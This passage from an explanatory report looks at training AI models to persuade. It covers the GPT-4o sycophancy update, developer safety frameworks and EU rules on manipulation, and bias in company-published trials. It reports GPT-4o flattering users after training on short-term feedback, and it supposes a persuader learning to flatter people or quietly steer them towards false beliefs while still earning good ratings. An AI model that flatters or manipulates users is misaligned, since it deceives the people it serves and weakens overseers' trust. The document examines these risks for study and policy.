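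The episode is therefore a useful warning for anyone who trains a persuader on ratings, although ChatGPT had no particular opinion to promote. It could please a resident who hated the food bin by agreeing with them. A persuader rewarded for changing opinions would gain nothing from agreeing, but it might still learn to flatter people to win their trust.

OpenAI also did not report measuring users' beliefs, so its account provides no evidence that the update changed them. The account does not isolate the cause either, because the update also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier post in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

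OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over it even when user trials look good. That would give expert testers' doubts more weight in future releases.

### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

Nine days before it began releasing that update, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. The original version set a "critical" threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers persuasion through OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

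Under its new Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assigns a risk to a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion but argued that OpenAI still has its own responsibility.

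OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the reasons were the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model and a break-in by another model during testing, not persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, but sets out no levels of dangerous ability for it, as it does for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

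Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because the harm depends on who sends the messages and why. It is less suited to a model whose training has made it manipulative, since the model would reach the public before anyone noticed. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within days, but the behaviour was conspicuous.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version of 17 April) sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google lists this as a misuse risk. It recommends only moderate security for such models because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation in randomised experiments that compare AI with a no-AI condition and measure both attitudes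 and behaviour.

Google's threshold concerns ability, so it would apply to a model that became manipulative through persuasion training. But Google might not notice the change. It decides whether an updated model needs a full reassessment by looking at features such as size and scores on general benchmarks, and persuasion training may not affect either. Google may also run shorter versions of its risk tests, which would be more likely to reveal the change.

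The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation.

### The EU's rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers of the most capable models must always consider (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Companies can choose another way to comply with the AI Act, the law behind the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

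Article 5 of the Act also bans supplying or using certain manipulative systems, including those that use subliminal techniques, if they distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An honest campaign for food bins would fall well outside the ban, even if the council had trained its persuader for months.

These policies and rules cover harmful uses, or abilities great enough to cause severe harm, but none prohibits training a model to be persuasive. This leaves room for legitimate uses such as health campaigns, but a developer can also train on clicks or changed opinions without violating any of them until the result is dangerous.

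Existing rules could also miss small models that persuade effectively. OpenAI's governance framework and the EU's rules on systemic risk apply to the most capable general models, which EU law identifies partly by the computing power used in training. AdLlama has only 7 billion parameters, and the small Llama model in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues was highly persuasive once a reward model chose its replies.

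### What company data leave out

Companies can observe real behaviour on a scale that academic researchers can rarely match. Meta's trial could detect a difference of two clicks per thousand views, which would not show up in a survey of a few hundred people. But even with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the margin of error was almost as large as the estimated gain.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose many companies ran trials as precise as Meta's, and the true gain was always 3 per cent. About one trial in six would find a statistically significant improvement, and the average gain measured in those trials would be nearly 8 per cent. If companies published only those trials, readers would think the training worked more than twice as well as it did. There is no evidence that Meta hid other trials, but all the researchers were current or former employees. The result also needs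 repeating because it is a single finding close to the usual threshold for significance.

Harmful effects are even less likely to become public if users don't notice them. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and explained what had gone wrong only after withdrawing the update. A model that gently steered users towards a product or a false belief might receive good ratings and few complaints.

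A company could look for such effects by surveying a random sample of people who saw its messages and a similar sample who did not, and by checking the messages for false claims. The council could do the same on a small scale by randomly choosing which streets receive the new leaflet, weighing the food waste from every street for several months, and asking residents in both groups what they believe about the scheme.
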